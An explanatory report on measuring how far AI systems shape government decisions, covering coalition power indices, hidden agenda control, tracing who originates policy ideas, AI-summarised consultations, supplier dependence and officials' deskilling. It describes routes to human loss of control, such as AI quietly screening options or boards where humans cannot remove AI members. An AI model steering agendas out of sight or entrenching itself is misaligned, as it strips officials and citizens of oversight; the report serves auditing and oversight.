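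Governments rarely give an AI system a formal vote, so a more likely case is a board of five humans who all read the same system's advice. If three of them almost always follow it, the system will settle most outcomes, but counting the seats or the ten possible three-member majorities would show only humans. An auditor could randomly vary whether members see the advice, as in the bail experiment in Wisconsin, and treat those whose votes shift toward it when they see it as part of the system's bloc.

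### How people could lose control

Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which AI could reduce human control, and each would affect the metrics differently.

The simplest is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If two of the five board members leave and nobody replaces them, the board is still entirely human, but the minimal coalitions go from ten groups of three to three groups of two.

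AI enfranchisement means that AI systems join the groups that make decisions. In the table above, the result appears only in the composition of the coalitions.

AI agenda control means that AI systems shape which options reach the people who choose. Suppose an AI system selects the proposals that go to an all-human board. An analyst who studies only the votes will find ten minimal coalitions of three people, just as before. If the analyst also includes the selection of proposals, nothing can pass without the system, so there are ten minimal coalitions of four and the system belongs to all of them. Larger minimal coalitions would normally suggest that power is more widely shared, but here people have less control than before. The metrics therefore depend on whether the analyst correctly identifies where the decision process starts.

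The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The board with three identical AI members has reached it. The definition also fits a country with a human dictator, who is a coalition of one, and a jury that must be unanimous, where the coalition is all twelve jurors and each has a veto. An analyst therefore needs to know the coalition's size and members before treating it as evidence of AI rule. If all its members are AI systems, people have lost control of that body.

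The end state requires AI systems to be the only decisive coalition "for every choice." If they were the only decisive coalition for parking permits while people still controlled taxes and the police, the government would be far from that end state.

### Blocking and initiating

Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. Such a rule would let people block decisions but might not let them initiate any.

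The sociologist James Coleman separated these two abilities in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968). Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, explains how to calculate them. The analyst lists every possible combination of yes and no votes and marks the ones in which the measure passes. A member has a "swing" in a passing combination if the measure would fail without that member's vote. Then

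power to prevent = swings ÷ combinations that pass

power to initiate = swings ÷ combinations that fail

The five-seat board has 32 possible combinations of votes. Under majority rule, 16 of them pass and each member has six swings, so a member's power to prevent action and power to initiate it are both 6 ÷ 16, or 37.5 per cent. If the board needs four votes out of five, six combinations pass, 26 fail, and each member has four swings. The power to prevent action then rises to 4 ÷ 6, or 67 per cent, and the power to initiate it falls to 4 ÷ 26, or 15 per cent.

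Suppose two of the five members of the board that needs four votes to pass a motion are AI systems. Every decisive coalition then includes at least two humans, so the board satisfies a rule requiring human presence. Any two of the three humans can block a proposal, but the humans cannot pass anything without an AI member's vote, including a motion to remove the AI members. A safer rule would also require at least one decisive coalition made up only of humans. The majority-rule board with two AI members meets this requirement because its three humans can pass a motion together.

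The UN Security Council's permanent members have strong vetoes but little power to initiate action. Coleman found that the Council's original rules nearly immobilised it and that enlargement further reduced its power to act. A resolution on a matter of substance now needs nine votes out of 15, with none of the five permanent members voting against. If every member votes yes or no, 848 of the 32,768 possible combinations pass. A permanent member could block any of these by switching to no, so its power to prevent action is 100 per cent. It could pass only 848 of the 31,920 failing combinations by switching to yes, so its power to initiate action is 2.7 per cent.

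If AI systems drafted every measure and a minister had to sign each one, the minister could veto any of them but would never get to consider a policy that the systems did not propose.

These formulas describe rules rather than behaviour, as Coleman acknowledged. Leech explains that they count every combination of votes equally because each member is free to vote either way, not because members vote at random. A minister may have a complete veto and never use it. To study initiative in practice, an auditor could list the measures that ministers asked for without prompting and check how many took effect. If that number fell each year while the government adopted as many measures as before, ministers would be initiating fewer measures and approving more that they had not initiated.

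### The second face of power

In a 1961 study, Robert Dahl investigated who ruled the American city of New Haven by examining whose preferences prevailed on important issues. Different groups won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite was in charge. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in 1962 that power has a second face. People with enough influence can keep a threatening issue off the agenda, so that only "safe" issues come to a vote. Someone who studied only the votes would then conclude that power was widely shared.

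The same criticism applies to override rates and planted errors, which measure what officials do with the options they receive. Boudreaux told RAND that agenda control by AI would be "practically invisible", because people would not know about the options it had excluded.

Agenda control can work even when every option reaches the vote. Suppose a committee of three must choose between *x*, *y* and *z*:

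- Member 1 prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*.
- Member 2 prefers *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.
- Member 3 prefers *z* to *x* and *x* to *y*.

If the committee's three members vote honestly on two options at a time, *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z*, and *z* beats *x*, each by two votes to one. The option introduced last will win. If the committee starts with *y* against *z*, *y* wins and then loses to *x*. If it starts with *x* against *y*, *x* wins and then loses to *z*. An AI system could determine the result just by scheduling the votes, without omitting an option or casting a vote. An auditor can detect this by asking members to rank all the options privately and then calculating whether a different order would have produced a different winner.

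Critics doubted that anyone could study the second face of power systematically. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that Bachrach and Baratz failed to distinguish covert control from a general bias in how a community works, and that their approach did not help empirical research. The objection was fair, because there is no limit to the number of issues a city council has never discussed.

The problem is easier to manage with AI. A software system can store every option it considered before it drew up a shortlist, which human committees seldom do. Auditors can also rerun the system with different instructions. If it never proposes tax rises, but starts to when an auditor deletes an instruction from a minister's staff, then the staff were setting the agenda. If it still omits them under neutral instructions, the omission probably comes from the model itself.

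### Who came up with the option

The most basic measure of agenda control is the share of options that came from AI. Counting AI-drafted documents does not measure this share, because the ideas in a document may not have come from whoever drafted it.

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to trace ideas through conversations with an AI assistant. The method, called CoTrace, uses language models to do the following:

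1. They identify what the user wants to produce, and break each message into separate actions, such as making a request or adding a constraint.
2. They list the requirements that the result should satisfy, and record who created, revised or deleted each one.
3. They judge whether earlier actions led to a requirement, either directly or indirectly. If the assistant's draft prompted the user to ask for a new section, the assistant had an indirect influence.
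4. They add up these influences to estimate how much the user and the assistant each contributed.

Human checks of a sample found the judgements more than 90 per cent accurate.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI assistants did almost all of the execution but only 11 to 26 per cent of the goal-shaping. Their share of the goal-shaping was larger for specific requirements than for overall aims. In the data-analysis conversations, the assistants eventually introduced more requirements than the users did.

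In government, the details of a policy can matter more than its aim. A minister might ask an AI system for a plan to "reduce benefit fraud without harming honest claimants". It might propose investigating anyone whose income changes by more than 15 per cent, suspending their payments in the meantime and giving them 14 days to reply. The minister set the goal, but the system chose the requirements that determine who loses money and for how long. An agency that used a method like CoTrace should therefore report separately where the goals and the requirements came from, and identify the requirements that affect people's rights or income.

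Vague instructions give AI more of this influence. Kim and colleagues ran simulations in which language models played both the user and the assistant. The assistant created 31 per cent of the requirements in ordinary sessions, 51 per cent when the user could steer with open questions such as "could you look into those topics?", and 70 per cent when the user could give only loose hints about its goal. An agency could therefore track how long and precise officials' instructions are as an early sign, although a short instruction may just mean that the task is routine.

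People may not notice this influence. In a small part of the study, ten people planned trips with an AI assistant and then saw an analysis of their conversations. Nine said it revealed something they had not noticed. On average, they lowered their rating of their own contribution to carrying out the task by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. One agreed with the final outputs but said they "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". If officials are similar, asking them who thought of a policy will not be enough to show how much an AI influenced it.

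The method has limits as a government indicator. It needs complete logs, and an official who had discussed an idea with an AI system at home would appear to have originated it. The conversations came from members of the public, and many of them used models that newer ones have since surpassed. In a separate set of real sessions, AI agents created only 6 per cent of the requirements in data analysis, compared with 47 per cent for chat assistants. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that agents shape goals less, but agents tend to act first and report afterwards, so they may make some choices without stating them as requirements.

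### What happens to the options people suggest

Suppose officials and members of the public suggest 30 options for reducing hospital waiting times, and an AI system suggests another 30. The system then shortlists six for the health minister, only one of which came from a person. The survival rate is 1 in 30 for human options and 5 in 30 for the AI's.

The AI's options may have been better. To check, an auditor could rewrite all 60 options in the same style and have experts rate them without knowing where they came from. If the experts rate the AI and human options equally, the system is favouring its own suggestions. The total number of human options also matters. If officials stop suggesting any because the system's list always looks complete, the survival rate will be uninformative.

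Boudreaux makes a habit of laying out ideas before asking a model anything. An office could do the same by having staff write down two or three options before they open the system's list. The auditor would then have a record of human ideas that the AI had not influenced, and it would be harder for those ideas to disappear unnoticed.

A survival rate does not show whether the discarded options would have changed any decisions, but the auditor can test this by restoring some of them. From 200 similar decisions, the auditor randomly selects 100 and adds to each shortlist one lawful, affordable option that the system discarded, in the same format as the others. If the deciders choose the restored option in 15 of the 100 cases, the system's screening determines the outcome in at least about 15 per cent of decisions like these. The true figure could be higher, because the auditor restores only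 one of many discarded options each time. If the deciders never choose the restored option, the screening probably saves them time without changing their decisions.

This test is safer than planting errors because the worst outcome is that an official chooses a lawful option the system ranked lower. However, it covers only options that a person or system has already identified. To look for others, an agency could occasionally ask a team to prepare a shortlist without AI and see whether officials prefer anything on it.

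### Similar proposals in different offices

When many offices use the same model, their proposals may start to look alike. Analysts can compare two proposals by listing the policy measures in each, then dividing the number they share by the total number of different measures across both. If one city's housing plan contains measures A, B, C and D and another's contains A, B, C and E, they share three out of five, so their similarity is 60 per cent. Comparing measures works better than comparing wording, because a model can phrase the same idea in many ways.

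Cities also copy each other and follow the same national laws, so some similarity has nothing to do with AI. Suppose average similarity rose from 30 to 55 per cent among cities that adopted a model, and from 30 to 40 per cent among cities without it. The model would account for about 15 points of the increase if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Comparing cities that use different models would help separate the influence of one model from that of AI in general.

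If cities adopt similar proposals, more residents benefit when the shared measure works. But a bad idea would also spread further, and fewer cities would be doing something different to compare it with.

### AI summaries of public consultations

Governments already use AI to condense what the public tells them. In Britain, the government's Incubator for AI built Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested it on a live Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures.

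Consult reads all the responses to a question, produces a long list of themes and condenses it. In the Scottish trial, four officials reviewed the lists and could ask for changes. A language model then assigned each response to one or more of the approved themes, and six reviewers checked its work.

The reviewers left the AI's themes unchanged for 60 per cent of responses. Makinson and colleagues also calculated a score for each response:

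2 × themes that both chose ÷ (themes the AI chose + themes the reviewer chose)

If the AI chose A and B and the reviewer chose A, B and C, the score is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. The average was 0.76. Two human reviewers in an earlier evaluation scored 0.81 when compared with each other, so the AI agreed with reviewers almost as closely as those two agreed with each other. But the Scottish reviewers saw the AI's answer before giving their own, which may have raised the score.

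The evaluation concludes that the reviewers' corrections had little effect on how the themes ranked. On the question it uses as its main example, no theme moved more than one place, but the top two swapped. The AI's most common theme had 318 responses and the next had 277. After the corrections, the second theme led by 329 to 250, so a minister who wanted to know the public's main concern would have got a different answer.

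The AI was much worse at noticing that a theme was missing. It used the label "Other", meant for responses that fitted no theme on the list, 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes or a way of recording negative comments, but others marked responses that raised something important the list had left out. The reviewers later said that most of these missing themes had been on the AI's original long list, so the AI had found them but they were lost before the final version. The officials who approved that version had seen both lists, so they were partly responsible for the loss. Agencies that use such tools should keep the long list and let reviewers consult it throughout.

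The British government also used Consult on more than 50,000 responses about the water industry. According to Public Sector Executive's *Government AI Tool delivering efficiency improvements*, the tool sorted them in two hours for £240 and helped to speed up policy decisions, including the one to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. Experts spent 22 hours checking the results. If that was their total working time, they had less than two seconds per response and cannot have read them all. Ministers' picture of what the public had said depended heavily on the tool's sorting, though this does not mean that AI made the decision to abolish Ofwat.

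Canada went further and used AI to help write the summary itself. The industry ministry's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (ISED, 2026) covers 64,600 responses from 11,300 participants and 32 reports by a panel of experts. Four language models sorted the material into themes. Human reviewers checked the work at several stages, and the ministry aimed to have at least 90 per cent of responses in the right category. Parts of the published text were "paraphrased or taken directly" from the AI's output.

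A summary can sort responses into the right categories and still misrepresent them. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* points out that the official summary didn't say how many people held each view. The outlet's keyword count found language about economic benefits in 35.6 per cent of responses and about AI's harms in 34.6 per cent. Productivity, which the summary featured prominently, appeared in 21 per cent. Keyword counts are crude, since someone who writes "ethics" may be repeating the question or dismissing the concern, but they give readers a rough idea of how common each theme was.

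The law professor Michael Geist argues in *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026) that the official summary of the 32 expert reports had a different problem: it left out most of the experts' disagreement and presented hard choices as balanced objectives. Geist used two AI tools to summarise the same reports and asked for the main disagreements as well as the main themes. The experts disagreed about how quickly and how broadly to regulate AI, and some blamed slow government procurement and funding decisions for Canada's difficulties.

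It is unclear whether AI caused this. Geist's tools found the disagreements when he asked for them, so the ministry's models may have omitted them because nobody asked. Officials may also have removed them while editing, as governments did long before AI. The ministry published the expert reports and the public responses, so outsiders can repeat the exercise with different models and instructions. But they cannot reproduce the original process. According to BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the ministry did not make clear which prompts, classification criteria and review procedures it used. With those details and the unedited AI output, an auditor could find the step at which the disagreements disappeared.

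People had also shaped the results before any AI read the responses. The ministry chose the 26 questions and gave the public 30 days to answer. Scassa notes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour those with time and resources. Even a summary that represented every response perfectly could leave out people who had no chance to respond.

To test whether an AI summary affects policy, a ministry could randomly give some officials the ordinary summary and others a version that adds the main disagreements and the number of people behind each view, then ask both groups to recommend a policy. If their recommendations differed, whoever or whatever wrote the summary would have some control over the decision. If they didn't differ, the officials may have made up their minds before reading it.

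## How far core services depend on particular AI systems

A government that dislikes an AI system's decisions can threaten to withdraw the system, but the threat is credible only if the government could cope without it. Suppose a benefits system's mistakes cost the public £10 million a year, and removing it would cost £60 million in late payments and emergency staffing. Over five years, removal would prevent only £50 million in losses from mistakes, so the government would keep the system even if officials disliked its decisions. Removal would be worthwhile over that period only if the mistakes cost more than £12 million a year. If better preparation cut the cost of removal to £30 million, that threshold would fall to £6 million a year.

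Dependence affects how far a system's decisions can drift from what the government wants before anyone removes it. The threats that Weingast and Moran describe make US agencies comply only because Congress can accept the consequences of carrying them out.

Dependence is not itself AI rule, since an agency can depend just as heavily on computers that apply rules people wrote, as Sweden's agencies did. But where AI makes a large share of the decisions, heavy dependence would mean that officials could not quickly go back to making them themselves.

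### Tracing a service to its model and cloud

An analyst can start by listing the core services, those that would soon put people's income, liberty or safety at risk if they stopped. For each one, the analyst records the vendor that sells the software, the AI model inside it and the cloud company whose computers run the model. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and the applications that people use. An agency often has a contract only for the application, so it has to ask the vendor about the other layers.

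Agencies may report their use of AI models inconsistently. The Financial Stability Board found that when financial firms buy a model and modify it, some report it as a third party's and others as their own. A government register that relied on agencies' own descriptions could list one model under both headings, making it look like two. The Board also suggests asking how much of the ordinary software an organisation buys relies on AI, because an agency can come to depend on a model without deciding to buy one.

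### Replacement time and tolerable interruption

Replacement time is how long it takes to restore a service by other means after an AI system is gone. The tolerable interruption is how long the service can be down before the outage causes serious harm. If the replacement time is longer than the tolerable interruption, the service depends on the system. The figures in this table are invented.

| Service | Replacement time | Tolerable interruption | Ratio |
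|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance dispatch | 2 hours | 5 minutes | 24 |
| Pension payments | 60 days | 20 days | 3 |
| Building permits | 60 days | 90 days | 0.7 |

Ambulance dispatch is the most dependent on its AI system and has by far the shortest replacement time. Pensions and permits take equally long to restore, but a two-month wait is harder for a pensioner who needs money than for a builder who needs a permit.

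"Working order" needs a definition, such as handling 95 per cent of the normal volume with no more errors than before. Without one, an agency could declare a service restored as soon as the first payment went out.

Replacement time also includes paperwork. According to Scientific American, US military staff replacing an AI model have to remove each connection to the old one separately, and the new one must pass strict security reviews before it can be used on a classified system. One expert told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". An estimate that covers only the engineering would leave out most of this work.

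Advance notice shortens the interruption, because the agency can prepare the replacement while the old system is still running. A service can survive a withdrawal if

replacement time − notice ≤ tolerable interruption

If the pension vendor must keep its system running for 45 days after either side ends the contract, the gap in payments falls from 60 days to 15, which pensioners can bear. A fire or bankruptcy comes without notice, so a service that could handle a planned withdrawal could still be badly exposed to a sudden one. An agency should report the results for both cases.

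Most agencies will have to estimate how long it would take to replace an AI system, and their estimates may be too optimistic. A drill gives better evidence. For example, an agency could move one regional office to another model for a month and record how long the office took to return to normal.

### The concentration index

If many services lose the same model at once, replacing it can take longer than the agencies estimated for each service alone. Suppose 12 services share a model, each takes 30 days to convert, and the government has enough engineers to convert three at a time. The last three services would return after 120 days, although each agency had honestly reported 30.

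The concentration index measures how much services rely on the same suppliers. If *sᵢ* is the share of core services that relies on supplier *i*, then

concentration index = Σ *sᵢ*²

Economists call this the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to study competition. It equals 1 if one supplier serves everything and approaches 0 if there are very many small suppliers. It is also the probability that two services chosen at random rely on the same supplier, if the same service can come up twice.

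Suppose three vendors supply 40, 35 and 25 per cent of a government's core services. The index is

0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345

If the first two vendors have built their products on the same model, one model supports 75 per cent of the services, and the index for models is

0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625

Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers. By this measure, the government has 2.9 vendors but only 1.6 models. If both models run in one company's cloud, the index for clouds is 1. An analyst looking only at vendor contracts would miss this concentration, so the index needs to be calculated separately for vendors, models and clouds.

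A government can have a low index and still have no backup. If it runs tax collection on one model and pensions on another, and weights them equally, its index is 0.5, but losing either model would stop a whole service unless the other could take over. The index also treats a supplier that could be replaced in an afternoon the same as one that would take a year to replace. It is best for finding shared points of failure, while replacement time is better for judging how serious they are.

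### What financial regulators measure

Financial regulators have already worked on this problem, because a failure at one technology company could disrupt many banks at once. The Financial Stability Board proposes indicators that a government could adapt with little change:

- the number of critical AI services, taken from registers that firms keep;
- how many of those services depend on a single provider or on closely connected ones;
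- the cost of switching to another AI service, the time it would take, and how rival services compare on price and performance;
- how many of the most important financial firms use outside AI for critical operations.

The Board counts a service as critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, critical operations or ability to meet key legal duties. For a government agency, the equivalent would be failing to make a legally required payment or decision.

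Practice is well behind these proposals. The Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, mostly from supervisors. It found little evidence that respondents were examining in depth whether firms could replace their AI services. Fewer than half collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. Supervisors who asked which services were critical mostly relied on the firms' own judgement.

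British regulators have some of the best published figures, which the Board summarises. Third parties implemented 33 per cent of AI uses in British financial services in 2024, up from 17 per cent in 2022. The three model providers that firms named most often accounted for 44 per cent of all mentions, up from 18 per cent. Depending on how the other mentions were divided, the concentration index could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.19, so the market for models was not yet very concentrated. The top three cloud providers had about three-quarters of cloud use. Firms rated only about 16 per cent of third-party implementations as highly material, so they could do without much of this work for a while. These figures are now two years old.

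Short outages can also provide evidence of dependence. The Board cites a working paper that found links between ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volume and price movements on financial markets. A government could similarly compare the number of cases its officials close during an AI outage with the number they close at the same hour in other weeks. If the number barely changes during a two-hour outage, officials can manage without the system for two hours, though perhaps only by putting off the harder cases.

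The EU has gone further and identified the technology suppliers that matter most to its financial sector. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the EU's three financial supervisory authorities collected these registers and then assessed the providers against criteria set out in the law: how much a large failure would disrupt financial services, how important the firms that rely on the provider are, whether they rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 companies as critical, and these are now under direct EU oversight.

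According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), the list includes large cloud companies, data centres, network providers and suppliers of specialised financial technology. These are mostly the lower layers of the supply chain, so the list is of little use for measuring reliance on particular AI models. But the method would suit a government well, because an authority that holds every register can see when many banks or ministries use the same supplier, which no single bank or ministry can see.

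### The South Korean data centre fire

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a fire broke out in a server room at a state-run data centre in Daejeon, South Korea. It affected the main public services portal, the postal system, the customs, police and fire agencies, and the mobile identity checks that people use for online banking, according to Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea restores some services after data centre fire* (2025).

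Officials first counted 647 systems affected by the NIRS fire and later corrected this to 709, according to Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. The government had missed 62 systems, about one in eleven, in its own building. Tracing AI models through several layers of private suppliers will probably be harder.

| Date in 2025 | Days since the fire | Systems restored | Share of 709 |
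|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 3 | 62 | 9% |
| 9 October | 13 | about 193 | 27% |
| 11 October | 15 | 238 | 34% |
| 23 October | 27 | about 450 | 63% |

The count for 29 September comes from the South China Morning Post's *South Korea faces digital firestorm after data centre blaze*, the one for 11 October from Asia Business Daily's *238 Systems Restored After NIRA Fire... Recovery Rate at 33.6%*, and the last from w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025). These counts put the median recovery time between 15 and 27 days. That is acceptable for a service people can do without for a month, but it would be disastrous for an emergency service.

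The fire did not directly damage most of the affected systems. *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025) reports that it directly damaged 96, which officials expected to take up to a month to recover. By 23 October about 259 systems were still down. Even if these included all 96 damaged systems, more than 160 others had been out of service for nearly four weeks because they shared a building with the damaged ones. A concentration index based on software vendors would not have revealed this risk.

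The counts also give a minor website the same weight as the national portal. The portal and the post office's financial services were among the first to return, so public access to services probably recovered faster than the table suggests.

Some services kept running without waiting for computer repairs. When travellers arriving in South Korea could not enter their address on the electronic arrival card, immigration officers checked and entered the addresses by hand, according to the South Korean Ministry of Justice's *Korea’s E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025). The address data came back after three days, but the replacement time for that part of border control was close to zero. How many other services could switch to manual work this way depends largely on whether staff still have the skills.

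### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

The best evidence about replacing an AI model comes from a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. By early 2026 Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that analyses intelligence and helps the military choose and rank targets. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February a senior official said the government might end the partnership, but "there'll have to be an orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Exclusive: Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

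The Pentagon could not immediately stop using Anthropic's model Claude when the government barred it in 2026. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Hegseth promised American troops would "never be held hostage" by technology companies but allowed six months for the handover. The military kept using Claude in its campaign in Iran while it waited for a replacement, according to Washington Post sources cited by McNamee in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to other models, according to *Pentagon Moving to Replace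 Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

Hegseth's six-month deadline, which would have fallen on 27 August, moved twice. A memo of 6 March gave units 180 days, until 2 September, and an almost identical memo of 2 April restarted the 180 days, to end on 29 September. Breaking Defense obtained the April memo, and its article *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May, when 49 of the 180 days had passed.

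Pentagon units could apply for an exemption to keep using Anthropic's AI beyond the six-month ramp-down only for mission-critical work with "no viable alternative", and had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Only the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could approve an exemption, CBS News reports. The number of exemptions requested or granted does not appear to be public. It would be a useful indicator, since each request is for a service that its own managers believe they cannot run without a particular model.

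Contractors had to find out where they used Claude before they could remove it. Software companies often build on each other's products, so a user may not know which applications rely on Anthropic. Breaking Defense warns that even compiling an accurate inventory could be complicated. The Air Force's research laboratory gave its contractors about three weeks to report every use.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved from Anthropic's models to others by 10 September. He also said that Maven had moved months earlier and that relying solely on one model had been a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, later than planned because the model was in several systems (cited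 in 정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). Palantir's technology chief said that month that the change had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

The replacement took about 220 days from Hegseth's announcement. Michael and Palantir have an interest in saying that it went well, and no independent body has published a comparison of the work before and after. If they are right, the Pentagon was not deeply dependent on Claude, at least when it had seven months to switch and the old model kept running. The episode doesn't show what would happen if Claude were withdrawn without notice.

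An unannounced test of this dependence came in June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company suspended them (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). Parts of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, then lost access to Mythos 5, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, report that the government agreed to lift the controls about two and a half weeks after the suspension. An auditor would want to know what work stopped in those weeks, what work moved to another model, and what work people did themselves.

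Two courts have since ruled on the original measures. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found the government-wide ban and the broad measures against the company unlawful. She pointed out that the government was still discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive work (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon could keep its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under a different law, so it can go on excluding Claude from its systems and from defence contracts (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

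The government's interest in Mythos suggests that replacing a model does not permanently end dependence. An agency can remove one model completely and then badly want a newer one from the same company. Replacement times need measuring again whenever the best available models change.

### Whether open-weight models reduce dependence

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numerical parameters the model learned in training, so a government can download a copy and run it on its own computers. The developer cannot then switch that copy off. The Financial Stability Board expects such models, especially small ones that need less computing power, to reduce reliance on particular providers.

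The government would still need chips, which come from the most concentrated part of the supply chain, and engineers to run the model. If it rented the computers from a cloud company, it would depend on that company instead of a model developer. If it kept the only copy in its own data centre, a fire like the one in Daejeon could stop the service.

Quality also constrains the use of open models. According to the Board, six of the 25 highest-ranked models on a public leaderboard in July 2025 had open-source licences, but proprietary models generally performed better and were more widely used. The six came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Minimax and Google, so a government unwilling to use Chinese models would have been limited to Google's. The rankings have since changed, but an agency can test how an open model compares with its usual one by running both on the same few hundred cases it has already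 closed and comparing the errors.

An open model may be most useful as a backup. If an agency has already connected one to its records, put it through security review and tested it, replacing the main system could take days instead of months. The backup would cost money to maintain, and the agency would have to retest it regularly because it could perform worse as laws and forms changed.

Open weights protect a government when a supplier goes bankrupt, raises its prices or refuses to serve it. They give much less protection when the government wants to stop using the model because of the decisions it produces, since the agency still has to find something else to do the work.

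### Dependence on a supplier, on AI or on computers

A single replacement time can hide what a service depends on, so an analyst should estimate separate times for losing one supplier's model, losing all AI, and losing computers as well. Suppose a benefits office would need 10 days to switch to another vendor's model, 200 days to return to staff and ordinary software, and three years to start working on paper. If claimants can wait 20 days, the office depends on AI and on computers, but not on its current supplier.

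The Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' AI models, so its 220 days measure dependence on a supplier. They do not show how long it would take to do the same work without AI. The Korean fire mostly measured dependence on computers and on one building. Neither event directly measured dependence on AI, the kind of dependence most relevant to AI rule. A government would probably need to run a drill to measure it.

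An office that can easily change vendors but cannot do without AI can bargain hard over price and service, but it may still have little choice over the decisions. If every available model tends to refuse the same kinds of claim, perhaps because the developers trained them on similar data, switching vendors will do little to change who gets paid. An auditor can test this by running several vendors' models on the same closed cases under the same instructions. If the models disagree on only 1 per cent of cases, switching vendors would change at most about 1 per cent of decisions, and the office has almost no choice of outcome unless it can change the instructions or have people decide.

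## Whether officials can still do the work without AI

A government can go back to having people decide cases only if it has enough fallback capacity, meaning the staff, skills, records and procedures that let an institution do its work without AI.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations benchmark their "reversibility capacity", their ability to restore human decision-making if they were losing it to AI. They say this depends on maintaining human expertise, institutional knowledge and "deliberative infrastructure", which presumably includes the meetings and panels where people debate decisions. Boudreaux told RAND that work has begun on "agency audits", which would assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

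In a benefits office, an auditor could check for:

- people who have done the task unaided, which excludes anyone who has only ever approved AI drafts;
- current written procedures, since a manual from before the AI arrived may describe rules that parliament has changed;
- readable records, including the claimant's original letters and wage slips as well as the system's summary of them;
- legal permission to work manually, because a regulation or contract might require every claim to pass through the software;
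- enough staff for the volume of claims.

An office needs all of these at once. If it scored 100 per cent on four of them and zero on access to records, it would average 80 per cent but could not decide any claims. The auditor should therefore report the lowest score instead of the average.

Documents and payroll data are enough to check most of the list. Skill is harder to check, because people can lose it without noticing.

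### Doctors who work with and without AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to highlight possible growths. After that, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. It excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the change, when doctors were still getting used to the AI.

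The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 145 of 648 procedures (22.4 per cent). The fall was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study for an American medical college, Zhou (2025) points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. The later group of patients also had more men, who have adenomas more often, but was slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall in detection, though other differences between the groups may remain. They also had no comparison group of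 doctors who had never used the AI.

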